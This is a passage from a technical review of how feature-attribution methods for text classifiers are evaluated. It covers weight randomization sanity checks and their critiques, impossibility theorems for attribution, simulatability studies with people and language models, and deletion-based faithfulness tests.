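Binder and his co-authors found a related weakness in structural similarity, which many image studies use to compare maps. For each small patch of two maps $A$ and $B$, the measure includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

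where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C$ is a small constant. They prove that, if negative covariance is ruled out, the expected similarity is lowest when the covariance is zero. Two maps of independent noise achieve this. A low similarity can therefore mean that a method responds to the weights or simply that its maps are noisy.

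They think this is why the plain gradient does so well on images. In networks of rectifier units, gradients have statistics that resemble noise.

Noise lowers the correlation between attributions before and after randomization, so a noisy method appears more sensitive to randomization than it is. Suppose a share $\lambda$ of the variance in each attribution is signal and the rest is independent noise. If the signals correlate at $r$, the attributions correlate at $\lambda r$. With $r = 0.6$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, the measured correlation is 0.3.

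Repeated runs on the same model and text reveal KernelSHAP's sampling noise, but not a gradient's irregularities, because those are the same in every run.

In the BERT results with random heads, the plain gradient changed least of the four methods. It should have changed the most if its scores were mostly noise, so noise does not explain these results.

### Disagreement with faithfulness measures

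Binder and his co-authors also compared the weight randomization test with an occlusion test on three image classifiers, using 1,000 photographs. In the occlusion test, they blurred the 30 regions with the highest average scores, one after another, and measured how far the model's output fell. Guided Backpropagation and several variants of LRP did much better in this test than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients, but did worse in the weight randomization test.

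They conclude that the randomization test should not be used to rank methods. This seems right, but the disagreement between the two tests doesn't show that the occlusion test ranks them correctly. Blurring an edge removes detail, while blurring a uniform patch of sky changes almost nothing, so a method that highlights edges will pick patches that affect the output when blurred, almost regardless of what the network has learned. Running a plain edge detector through the occlusion test would show how much of Guided Backpropagation's lead comes from highlighting edges.

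Binder and his co-authors acknowledge that occlusion produces partly implausible images and that the result depends on what replaces each region. Binder and at least three of his co-authors helped develop LRP, so an independent replication would be valuable.

Deletion tests and weight randomization tests can disagree on text, because each detects a fault that the other misses. The dictionary of opinion words from the first section would probably do well in a deletion test, since deleting the words it highlights would quickly flip an accurate sentiment classifier's prediction. But it highlights the same words whatever the model, so it fails the weight randomization test, as it should. The random number generator passes the randomization test but does no better than chance in a deletion test.

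### What randomization leaves behind

The argument assumes that randomization removes what the model learned. Randomizing only the head leaves what the encoder learned in place, and cascading randomization leaves much of it in place until the last steps.

Binder and his co-authors prove that strong activations tend to remain influential when the weights above them are random. Take two groups of non-negative activations, with every activation in the strong group at least $K$ times as large as any in the weak group. Give them independent normal weights with mean zero, and suppose that the strong group's total contribution is positive. The probability that the weak group contributes at least as much is at most

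$$\frac12 - \frac1\pi \arctan\!\left(\frac{K}{\gamma}\right), \qquad \gamma = \sqrt{\frac{\text{size of weak group}}{\text{size of strong group}}} .$$

With $K = 5$, this is about 6% for groups of equal size and about 12% if the weak group has four times as many units. Image regions that strongly activate the last intact layer will therefore usually dominate a faithful attribution before and after randomization. A method whose maps change more than this is not better and may just be noisier.

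Vector length matters less for comparing tokens in BERT, because layer normalization gives all the token vectors roughly the same length. If token rankings stay similar when the head is replaced, the encoder's Jacobians are a more likely reason than vector length.

The researchers' experiment with skip connections is more relevant to text, since transformers have them around every attention and feed-forward block. They randomized one layer of ResNet-34, an image classifier, and its scores for 1,000 classes still correlated clearly with the original scores. The LRP maps barely changed. LRP can separate the relevance that flows through the skip connection from the relevance that flows through the random weights, and only the second part had changed much. A completely different map would have been wrong, because the model was still computing much the same thing.

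DistilRoBERTa with a random head still classified 80% of SST-2 sentences correctly, so a faithful method could give it attributions similar to those of the trained model. Testers should therefore report how much the model's outputs changed as well as how much the attributions changed.

Binder and his co-authors suggest comparing attributions only for features that the intact layers respond to, and leaving out whatever passes through the skip connections. They note that both corrections are hard to define in general and would need adapting to each architecture.

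Randomizing every weight avoids most of these problems but leaves the architecture unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that random networks have non-trivial representations, so an attribution that doesn't depend on the weights could still reveal something about the architecture. They recommend using such an attribution only where knowing the architecture is enough.

### The same attribution can be right for both models

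An attribution can depend on the weights and still be the same for two different models if both respond to the same part of the input. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) illustrates this with images of handwritten digits. A trained network uses the digit because it determines the class, and a random network may respond to it because the image contains nothing else. Maps that highlight the digit could be correct for both networks, so their similarity would not count against the method.

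Yona and Greenfeld describe this as confounding. The task determines what the trained model learns, and it also determines which images the tester uses. To remove the influence of any single task, they propose averaging over tasks. For an image $x$, they define the effect of training on the map $S$ as

$$\Lambda(x) = \sum_t \big(S(x; M_t) - S(x; M')\big)\, \Pr(t \mid x),$$

where $M_t$ is a model trained on task $t$ and $M'$ is a random model. "Confounding" is arguably not quite the right word, because for any one task the two maps explain the same image and differ only in the model. But the task does affect how large a difference a correct method should produce, which is enough for their objection.

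They then designed tasks for which the trained and random models should have different maps. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits, and the network had to detect whether anything was missing. In another, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit, and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the addition. In a third, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one determined the label.

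Guided Backpropagation, which had failed the original test, now produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the espresso example, the trained network's map covered only the espresso, while a random network's map covered both photographs. The plain gradient did equally well. Yona and Greenfeld show example maps rather than similarity scores, but the examples are enough to show that Guided Backpropagation is not always independent of the weights.

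They don't dispute that an explanation has to depend on the model, but they worry that this condition may be too weak to separate methods, since both methods met it on their tasks. Chaszczewicz similarly concludes that failing the weight randomization test shows only that a method produces plausible explanations regardless of training for some combinations of network and task, not that it is insensitive to weights in general.

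The problem seems at least as serious for text, because a pretrained encoder may be especially sensitive to "superb" under any head.

A text version of the photograph pairs would avoid this. The tester could join a film review and a news item of equal length in random order, then train one classifier to predict the review's sentiment and another to predict the news item's topic. A good method should find nearly all the top tokens in the review for the sentiment classifier and in the news item for the topic classifier. For a fully random model, there is no reason to expect either half to dominate on average. If a method gives the same attributions even here, the task can't explain the similarity.

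### What counts as unchanged

The argument also requires that the attributions don't change, and whether they appear to change can depend on how people measure and display them. Sundararajan and Taly made this objection in *A Note about*, their reply to the workshop paper on random networks. Besides the correlations discussed earlier, they criticised the paper's pictures for showing absolute values, which gives pixels with positive and negative scores the same colour. When they used separate colours, parts of a handwritten "8" switched from positive to negative as they randomized the network. The original pictures also used the full brightness range for each map, which hid that the scores were shrinking towards a total of zero.

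They considered only Integrated Gradients on handwritten digits, and argued that the workshop paper had not shown the method to be untrustworthy, without claiming that it was trustworthy.

Adebayo and colleagues added a note to the workshop paper that refers readers to *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* for a response. The two groups' measurements are largely consistent. The groups disagree mainly about whether the disrupted signs or the still visible outline of the input matters more, which depends on what the user sees.

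The way software highlights text can also hide changes in the scores. A reader will notice when "good" changes sign if positive scores are green and negative ones are red, but not if the colours show only the strength of each score. If the software scales the colours separately for each model, a score of 0.70 from the trained model and 0.007 from the randomized one can look equally strong. The test should therefore use the scores in the form that users will see.

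Whether a method passes can also depend on the similarity measure. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compares attribution maps from an image transformer before and after full randomization, on 28 images. The model's built-in attribution method appears to fail clearly on cosine similarity (0.963) but to pass on rank correlation (−0.163) and on overlap of the top tenth (0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance).

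Smooth maps can easily produce such a result. If two unrelated sets of positive scores each vary by about 20% around their mean, their cosine similarity is $1/(1 + 0.2^2) \approx 0.96$. Nearly uniform attention weights could have the same effect.

*qZACH-ViT* describes Integrated Gradients as the most clearly sensitive method on all four of the paper's measures. Yet the top-tenth overlap for Integrated Gradients was 0.225, more than twice the chance level and the second highest of the six methods. Its cosine similarity was the lowest, but that mostly reflects its less uniform scores.

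### Ruling out a method for a task

Adebayo and colleagues interpret their tests more modestly, which avoids many of these objections. Every explanation method has some invariances, and a user can reject a method if one of them is incompatible with the task. For example, someone who wants to debug a model can't use maps that stay the same when the model is broken. They hoped their paper would lead to more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

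The abstract of "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" makes the stronger claim that some methods are independent of both the model and the data. Yona and Greenfeld's examples contradict this for Guided Backpropagation. But the method is still unsuitable for debugging an ordinary photograph classifier if its maps for that classifier don't change when the weights do.

Binder and his co-authors would accept the test only as a binary check of whether randomization changes the attributions at all. Noisy methods score better when larger changes count as better, and a binary check avoids this, but almost any method can pass it. Hedström and colleagues found that the attributions from every method they tested, including Guided Backpropagation, changed to some degree, so all the methods passed the binary version.

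A threshold based on the intended use is a reasonable compromise. Suppose an engineer has two classifiers, one trained and one with a random head, and wants to tell them apart by comparing their attributions for a single text with those of a trained reference model. In the BERT experiments, the average overlap under Integrated Gradients was 0.56 with a second trained model and 0.50 with a random head. If the overlaps for individual texts are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.2 (a guess), the trained classifier would have the higher overlap only about 58% of the time. With KernelSHAP's averages of 0.65 and 0.29, the figure would be about 90%. Randomizing the head changes the attributions under both methods, but only KernelSHAP's change is large enough for this purpose.

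### Two repaired versions of the test

Hedström and colleagues proposed Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT, two modified versions of the weight randomization test (MPRT stands for model parameter randomization test). An earlier version of the work, *Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023), appeared at a workshop.

Smooth MPRT randomizes the layers from the bottom up and, after each step, repeats the averaging over 50 noisy copies described earlier. It narrowed the gap between noisy and less noisy methods only slightly. The largest difference in structural similarity between any two methods fell from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If the averaging removed most of the noise, noise accounts for only about a tenth of the gap.

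Smooth MPRT also changes the method under test. Averaging the gradient over noisy inputs is SmoothGrad, so a Smooth MPRT result for the gradient is a result for SmoothGrad. Hedström and colleagues acknowledge this overlap. They also acknowledge that noisiness may be a fault in the attribution method that an evaluation should not remove.

Efficient MPRT is the entropy comparison described earlier. It needs only two attributions per input, one from the trained model and one from the fully randomized model, so there is no need to choose which layers to randomize first. It also detects the simple random number generator, because random scores have about the same entropy before and after the model is randomized, so the expected increase is close to zero.

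However, a slightly more elaborate generator would still pass if it returned a few extreme numbers when the model is confident and evenly spread numbers when it is not. Hedström and colleagues' results also show that the test does not reliably identify useless attributions. The random attributions they included as a baseline usually ranked lower than in the original test, but LRP, GradCAM and SmoothGrad sometimes ranked below them by small margins. No method was consistently best, and Guided Backpropagation ranked above the gradient methods that had ranked above it in the original test.

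"Sanity Checks Revisited" compares the original model parameter randomization test (MPRT) with two new versions, Smooth MPRT and Efficient MPRT. It measures whether each test gives stable results after small disturbances to the inputs or weights and different results after severe ones, across 16 combinations of model, dataset and group of attribution methods. One of the new versions scored highest in every combination, but the averages were close: 0.65 for Efficient MPRT, 0.62 for Smooth MPRT and 0.61 for the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. These scores measure consistency, not whether a test identifies the faithful methods.

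Neither version solves the problem that Yona and Greenfeld identified, which is that a correct attribution may be similar for a trained and a random model. Passing either version also doesn't show that a method highlights the right words.

All of Hedström and colleagues' experiments used image classifiers, and a search found no use of either version on text. Smooth MPRT should be fairly easy to adapt by adding noise to the embeddings, although the noisy vectors would no longer correspond to real words. Efficient MPRT's results depend on the number of histogram bins when texts are short. A more basic problem is that it assumes a random model's attributions are more disordered than a trained model's, which may be false for a transformer.

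In a freshly initialized BERT classifier that reads only the start marker's final vector, the marker's embedding reaches the output directly through the skip connections. A faithful method might therefore give the marker one large score and all other tokens tiny ones. With 20 tokens, the histogram would have one score in one bin and 19 in another, and its entropy would be 0.20. If the trained model's scores fell into five bins with counts of 12, 4, 2, 1 and 1, their entropy would be 1.16. The Efficient MPRT result would be a fall of 83%, even though the method had described both models correctly.

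### Interpreting the outcomes on text

The conclusion a result supports depends on which weights the tester randomized. In the table, "unchanged" means that a randomized model's attributions are about as similar to the original model's as a second trained model's are.

| Weights randomized | Attributions | What this supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head only | Unchanged | They reveal little about what the head learned | Whether they depend on the encoder |
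| Head only | Changed | They depend on the head | Whether they highlight the right words |
| All, including embeddings | Unchanged | Their pattern on these texts doesn't come from training | Whether other texts or another reduction would give a different result |
| All, including embeddings | Changed | They depend on some of the weights | Which weights matter, and whether the scores are correct |

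How much a head-only failure matters depends on how the classifier was trained. If the encoder stayed frozen, the head contains everything the classifier learned from the labels, so an attribution that doesn't depend on the head, such as attention, can't explain any of it. If fine-tuning changed the whole encoder, much of what the classifier learned may be in the encoder, and the same failure rules out much less. In both cases, the attribution may still describe how the encoder processes the text.

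Failing a test that randomizes only the head is also weaker evidence against an attribution method when the random head still separates the classes. In that case, the tester can delete the top-ranked words and compare how the outputs of the original and randomized models change. If they change similarly, the similar attributions may be correct.

A failure under full randomization is more serious, because no trained weights remain to explain the similarity. The attributions must reflect something else the models share, such as word positions, padding, the architecture or the method's own formula. This makes the method unsuitable for finding out what the model learned when applied to such texts, at least with the same reduction and display.

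A pass is most informative when the tester randomizes only the head and compares the magnitudes of the scores, because a new head can reverse the scores' signs even if the same words still rank highest. A pass is easier to get under full randomization and gives less information about which weights the scores depend on. After either kind of pass, the tester still needs to change words in the text to find out whether the scores match the words' effects on the output.

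## Whether attributions that pass predict behaviour on new inputs

Suppose an engineer has token attributions for a hundred film reviews and wants to predict how the classifier will treat other texts. In the edited-input version of this task, the engineer sees the attribution for one review and predicts the output after the review is edited, such as by replacing "superb" with "decent". In the new-input version, the engineer studies attributions for some reviews and predicts the output for a different one. The new review's attribution must stay hidden because computing it requires running the model, and the scores can reveal the model's output.

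Forecasting accuracy means little on its own, since people also learn a lot from seeing texts and outputs without any scores. The useful quantity is the gain,

$$G = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}},$$

where $A$ is the share of correct forecasts with and without the attributions.

An attribution method can be sensitive to a model's weights without helping to predict the model's output on new text. Write $E(M, x)$ for the attribution of model $M$ on text $x$. The weight randomization test compares $E(M, x)$ with $E(M', x)$, where $M'$ is a copy of $M$ with randomized weights. Both attributions are for the same text, whereas a forecast uses $E(M, x)$ to predict $M(x')$, the model's output on a different text. For example, someone could alter a classifier so that its output for $x'$ reverses but nothing changes in a small region around $x$. The gradient at $x$ would be the same for both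 versions, and so would its similarity to the gradient of any randomized copy. But a forecast for $x'$ that is correct for one version would be wrong for the other.

### Equal attributions, opposite responses

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values use the model's behaviour away from $x$ as well as at $x$. Even so, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that these methods can do no better than guessing at predicting behaviour on new inputs. Their theorem covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity. Completeness here means that the scores add up to $f(x)$ minus the average output over a baseline distribution. Linearity means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone.

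The user wants to know how the output depends on feature $j$ within a distance $\delta$ of its current value. Bilodeau and colleagues assume that the baseline distribution puts some probability outside this neighbourhood. They also assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question inside the neighbourhood with piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Moderately sized ReLU networks satisfy this second assumption.

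Take any two local behaviours, such as a rising and a falling output, and any rule that chooses between them using only the attribution at $x$. Let the specificity be the rule's lowest probability of being right over all models with the first behaviour, and the sensitivity its lowest probability over all models with the second. The theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

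A coin flip, with 0.5 for both, already reaches this limit.

The proof constructs a model with any chosen local behaviour and any chosen score. A small example with one feature $t$, baseline 0 and input $t = 2$ shows how:

$$f_A(t) = t, \qquad f_B(t) = \begin{cases} 3t & t \le 1 \\ 4 - t & t > 1. \end{cases}$$

Both functions are 0 at the baseline and 2 at the input, so completeness requires a score of 2 for each. Raising $t$ to 2.5 raises $f_A$ to 2.5 and lowers $f_B$ to 1.5. Adding functions of other features leaves the score at 2 because of linearity.

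Suppose two text classifiers each add up the contributions of the words in their input. In both, the mask token contributes 0 and "good" contributes 2, but "great" contributes 3 in the first and 1 in the second. "Good" gets a score of 2 from either classifier, yet replacing it with "great" raises the first classifier's output by 1 and lowers the second's by 1. The score measures only the difference between "good" and the mask, so it contains no information about any other word.

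The score does predict what happens when the mask replaces "good", but only because these classifiers add up their words. When words interact, even that forecast can fail. Let $a$ and $b$ be 1 if "superb" and "moving" are present and 0 if they are not. With a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients and exact Shapley values both give 0.5 to each word in all three of these classifiers:

| Classifier | Score of each word | Drop after deleting "superb" | Drop after deleting both |
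|---|---|---|---|
| Either word is enough: $a + b - ab$ | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Each word adds half: $(a + b)/2$ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both words are needed: $ab$ | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Leave-one-out correctly predicts the effect of deleting a single word, by definition. However, in the first classifier it gives both words a score of zero, even though deleting them together removes the whole output.

### Limits of the theorem

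The theorem describes the worst case over a very flexible class of models, and training may rarely produce anything like $f_B$. If the model is linear, most attribution methods recover its behaviour correctly. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also tested trained networks, ten on each of five tabular and three image datasets, but none on text. They used attributions to predict whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP (attributions based on Shapley values) and Integrated Gradients came close to random guessing in almost every experiment. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.

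The theorem also assumes continuous features. Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete features that take more than a few values, which would include words, but they don't prove it. Embeddings are continuous, but only a finite number of them correspond to tokens, so a model can behave strangely between those points without this affecting its output on any text.

The theorem also assumes that the user sees the attribution for only one input, which is a more important limit for the new-input task. Someone who also saw the attribution for a review containing "great" would find a score of 3 under the first classifier and 1 under the second, and could tell the classifiers apart. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out learning a model's behaviour from many attributions, but whether people can do this in practice has to be tested.

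The gradient is linear in this sense but not complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient shows whether the output responds to sufficiently small changes. In the example above, the slopes at $t = 2$ are +1 and −1. This guarantee is of limited use for text, because replacing one word with another changes the embedding by more than a very small step.

Running the model more often restores what the attribution leaves out. Suppose the output changes by at most $L$ per unit of a feature, and the user wants to detect a response of size $\varepsilon$ within a distance $\delta$. Bilodeau and colleagues describe a test that samples $n$ nearby values, never raises a false alarm, and detects the response with probability

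$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n .$$

With $L = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.05$, five runs give 92%. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together. For ten features, getting over 90% takes an estimated 20,000 runs.

Running a model once on an edited sentence shows exactly how it behaves on that sentence, so there is no need to predict it. But trying every entry in BERT's vocabulary takes about 30,000 runs at one position and about 900 million at two. Attributions could be useful for narrowing this search, or for helping people anticipate how the model will behave on texts that nobody has written yet.

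### People predicting a classifier's outputs

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran an early test of this kind with people. They criticised previous studies for showing people explanations of the same examples whose outputs they had to predict. LIME's display, for instance, includes a predicted probability, which nearly always reveals the class.

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates with some training in computer science or statistics and collected more than 2,100 responses. In the new-input test, each student studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 other inputs. The student then saw the same 16 examples with explanations and made the predictions again. In the edited-input test, the student saw an input, its output and an explanation, and predicted the output for an altered version. They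 balanced the inputs between those the model classified correctly and those it didn't, so that students couldn't succeed by working out the true label.

On film-review excerpts, students predicted the classifier's output correctly 62.7% of the time without explanations. LIME, which showed five words with their weights, added 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −9 to +11. None of the five explanation methods produced a clear gain on text. On tabular data about people's incomes, LIME added a statistically significant 11 points.

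The text result pools the two kinds of test, and its interval is wide enough to include a useful gain. The classifier also had a 2016 architecture rather than a transformer. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that a list of highlighted words is enough to predict a text classifier's behaviour. The students' ratings of the explanations also didn't predict how much the explanations helped them on edited inputs, which is another reason to distrust highlights that look convincing.

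### Language models as the readers

Studies with people are expensive, so researchers now often give the forecasting task to a language model. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) gave four language models a task description, some example texts with a classifier's predictions, and LIME word scores for those examples. The language models then predicted the classifier's outputs for new texts that had no scores. For comparison, they repeated the task with the scores removed from the examples.

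Qwen-3.5-9B's gain from the scores was statistically significant but small relative to the variation between settings. Gemma-4-12B and Phi-4 also showed small gains from explanations, while Llama-3.1-8B showed the opposite pattern. The gains were clearest on a dataset of easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance.

The gains may have been small because simulators could already predict much of the classifier's behaviour without seeing any of its predictions. In a control that gave them only the task and the class names, they agreed with the classifier more than 70% of the time on several datasets. The test set contained equal numbers of right and wrong predictions, so always giving the true label would score 50%, and a score of 70% requires matching at least 40% of the classifier's errors. Perhaps some texts are ambiguous or mislabelled, so that any competent reader would disagree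 with the label in the same way.

On IMDB, the simulators' predictions matched the true labels nearly 100% of the time, whatever the prompt contained. Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators mostly solved the classification task themselves, though they don't claim that the simulators ignored the scores entirely. Telling a simulator to imitate the classifier generally made its predictions worse. All the simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and answered without extended reasoning, so a stronger model might make better use of the scores.

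Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1" removes this shortcut but creates another. Poché and colleagues tested a concept-based explanation that only named the predicted class. It beat every other concept method because the simulator could learn from it what each label meant. Token scores could leak the same information. For example, a high score for "superb" beside "Class 1" shows that Class 1 means favourable. The dictionary of opinion words from the first section would then also improve forecasts, even though it contains no information about the classifier.

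Some studies use "simulatability" for an easier task. In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (2024), a second network learns to imitate a model's predictions and receives each unseen test input together with its explanation. A good score on this task doesn't show that attributions for earlier texts help predict the model's behaviour on new ones.

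### A different question about the same passage

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested predictions on partly new inputs, where the question changed but the passage stayed the same. It used 1,204 pairs of questions about Wikipedia passages from SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. A judge, GPT-5-mini, saw a model's answer to one question in each pair and predicted its answer to the other, with or without an explanation of the first answer. The attributions came from a method that perturbs parts of the passage, and a fixed template turned the highest-scoring part into a sentence.

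The table lists the change in the percentage of exactly correct forecasts.

| Explanation of the first answer | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring token | −0.3 | −1.1 | +0.6 |
| Highest-scoring sentence | +16.9 | +9.9 | +14.7 |
| The model's own step-by-step reasoning | +24.0 | +18.4 | +22.3 |

Naming the top token didn't help the judge, and naming the top three helped only slightly. The large gain from naming sentences is harder to interpret, because the judge already had the passage and it isn't obvious why the sentence behind one answer should help predict the answer to another question.

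The gain also seems to depend on how the reader uses the explanation. Hong and Roth trained small student models to imitate each question-answering model, with and without its explanations. For template-based attributions, the gains in this experiment correlated weakly or negatively with the gains under the judge. Each correlation appears to rest on only six values (three models and two accuracy measures), so this result is tentative.

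One of their controls would also be useful for token attributions. They gave the judge one model's reasoning and asked it to predict a different model's answers. Llama's reasoning improved forecasts of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average, compared with 24.0 points for Llama's own answers. About three quarters of the gain therefore came from information about the passage and the questions that would help predict any competent model's answers.

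### Edits to the explained text

Most recent tests on language models evaluate an attribution on edited versions of the text it explains. They change the tokens with the highest scores and judge the attribution by how the output changes. This resembles the edited-input task, except that nobody predicts the output beforehand.

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tried to keep the edited texts natural. They masked the top 10% of tokens and had a separate language model fill the gaps to suggest another class. If the prediction didn't flip, they masked another 10%, up to half the text. The table shows their results for a fine-tuned Gemma-2b, a generative model from Google, on 200 texts per dataset, averaged over three such editors. Lower values are better.

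| Ranking | SST-2 | IMDB | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, L2 norm | 33.9% | 31.3% | 43.6% |
| Leave-one-out | 35.2% | 33.3% | 42.6% |
| Gradient times input | 41.0% | 36.3% | 43.3% |
| Integrated Gradients | 45.1% | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 45.0% | 43.8% | 44.9% |
| Random numbers | 45.0% | 43.2% | 44.7% |

Texts that never flipped count as 50%, which shrinks the differences between methods. Even so, the gradient norm clearly did better than random numbers on two of the three datasets, while KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did no better than random numbers on any of them.

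This nearly reverses the ranking that Zafar and colleagues found on BERT. It suggests that KernelSHAP may have done well there partly because it used the same replacement token as the score, though the two studies also differed in model and many settings. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh ran Integrated Gradients with only five steps and a zero baseline, which may have weakened its results.

The type of replacement matters most for models that haven't been fine-tuned on the task. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh counted an edited sentence as abnormal if it was less probable than 99% of the originals. For the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2b, at least 97% of sentences with unknown-word tokens were abnormal, compared with only 1 to 11% of those rewritten by an editor. For the fine-tuned version, at most 2.3% were abnormal with any replacement. A deletion test on a general-purpose model may therefore mostly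 measure the model's reaction to broken text.

Later comparisons on larger models don't agree on a ranking. *Noiser* (Ghasemi Madani, Gema and colleagues, 2025) compared ten methods on six language models with 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. Its faithfulness score blanks out or keeps part of each token's embedding in proportion to the token's attribution, then takes the logarithm of the result relative to random scores, so zero means no better than random. On a collection of factual statements, the paper's own method, also called Noiser, averaged 1.81, and the other nine averaged between −0.04 and 0.59. The measure may favour Noiser, which computes its scores by adding noise to embeddings, because the measure also damages embeddings.

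*Layer-wise Target Propagation* used the same collection of facts but zeroed out whole embeddings. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, last-layer attention came second of nine methods with a total of 19.6, while gradient times input got 8.7, about the same as random scores (8.6). Ghasemi Madani and colleagues found the reverse order on the closely related Llama3-8B, where attention scored −0.01 and gradient times input 0.59. In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, the plain gradient also did slightly worse than random scores on IMDB reviews, although the gradient's norm had done best on IMDB with Gemma. A ranking from one of these papers may not hold for another model or another way of damaging the input.

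Even a method that did best on every such test might not help predict outputs on new texts, because it would only have found the words that one output depended on. In the classifier that needs both "superb" and "moving", deleting either word from a review that contains both removes the whole output. A reader who concluded from this that "superb" is decisive would be wrong about every review that contains "superb" without "moving".

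Ghasemi Madani and colleagues also gave the highest-scoring half of the words to Llama-3.3-70B and prompted it to complete the statement. This measures whether the words are enough for a different model, which may complete the statement from a fact it learned in training. Llama would probably answer "basketball" given only "LeBron James", whichever words the original model had used.

### The missing joint study

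None of these studies measures both sensitivity to randomization and forecasting accuracy for the same attribution methods on text. The closest comparison combines two separate experiments. In the study by Zafar and colleagues, the gradient norm changed least under a random head and KernelSHAP changed most. In the other experiment, on Gemma, choosing edits by gradient norm worked best, while choosing them by KernelSHAP worked no better than chance. This is only a hint, because the models, settings and number of random layers differed, and choosing edits isn't forecasting. It fits the disagreement between randomization and faithfulness rankings on images, however.

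A joint study could use about twelve methods, counting each combination of formula, reduction and baseline separately. Suitable models would be BERT, RoBERTa and a small generative model, each fine-tuned as a classifier. At least one dataset should assign classes by an invented rule, so that prior knowledge doesn't help the reader.

For each method, the tester would compute the average absolute rank correlation between the attributions of two trained models, $\bar\rho_{\text{trained}}$, and between those of a trained and a randomized model, $\bar\rho_{\text{random}}$. The sensitivity is

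$$S = \bar\rho_{\text{trained}} - \bar\rho_{\text{random}},$$

computed separately for random heads and fully random models, with 20 draws of each. Absolute correlations keep a simple reversal of signs from counting as sensitivity.

A fixed rule can make the forecasts, which avoids a reader who solves the task unaided. It averages each word's score $\bar a(w)$ over the explained texts and adds up the averages for a new text:

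$$\hat f(x') = c + \sum_{w \in x'} \bar a(w),$$

where the constant $c$ comes from the explained texts. For gradient times input on a linear classifier, this forecast is exact if every word has appeared before. The comparison forecast uses the same texts and outputs but no attributions, and fits one weight per word by regression. The difference in accuracy is the gain $G$. Half of the new texts should be ones that the model gets wrong.

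For edited texts, the tester would replace one word and predict the change in output from the two words' scores. Methods that return norms can't predict the direction of the change, so the tester should also record how well each method predicts its size. Repeating the predictions with attributions from a second trained model would show how much of the gain is specific to the model, as Hong and Roth's swap did for reasoning.

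The result to report is the Spearman correlation between $S$ and $G$ across methods, for each model and dataset. If $S$ and $G$ were unrelated, this correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.30 with twelve methods, so a single correlation would have to exceed about 0.6 to be convincing. Consistency across several models and datasets would be better evidence than one high value.

The study should include the dictionary of opinion words and the modified random number generator as controls, but exclude them from the correlation. The dictionary has zero sensitivity but its forecasts may be good, while the generator has high sensitivity and its forecasts are useless. Including both would therefore lower the correlation regardless of how the real methods performed.

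A test with people should come afterwards and cover at most two or three methods. Hase and Bansal collected 190 responses for LIME on text, which gave a margin of error of about 10 points. Reducing it to 3 points would take about 1,900 responses per method, and more if each student answers many questions.
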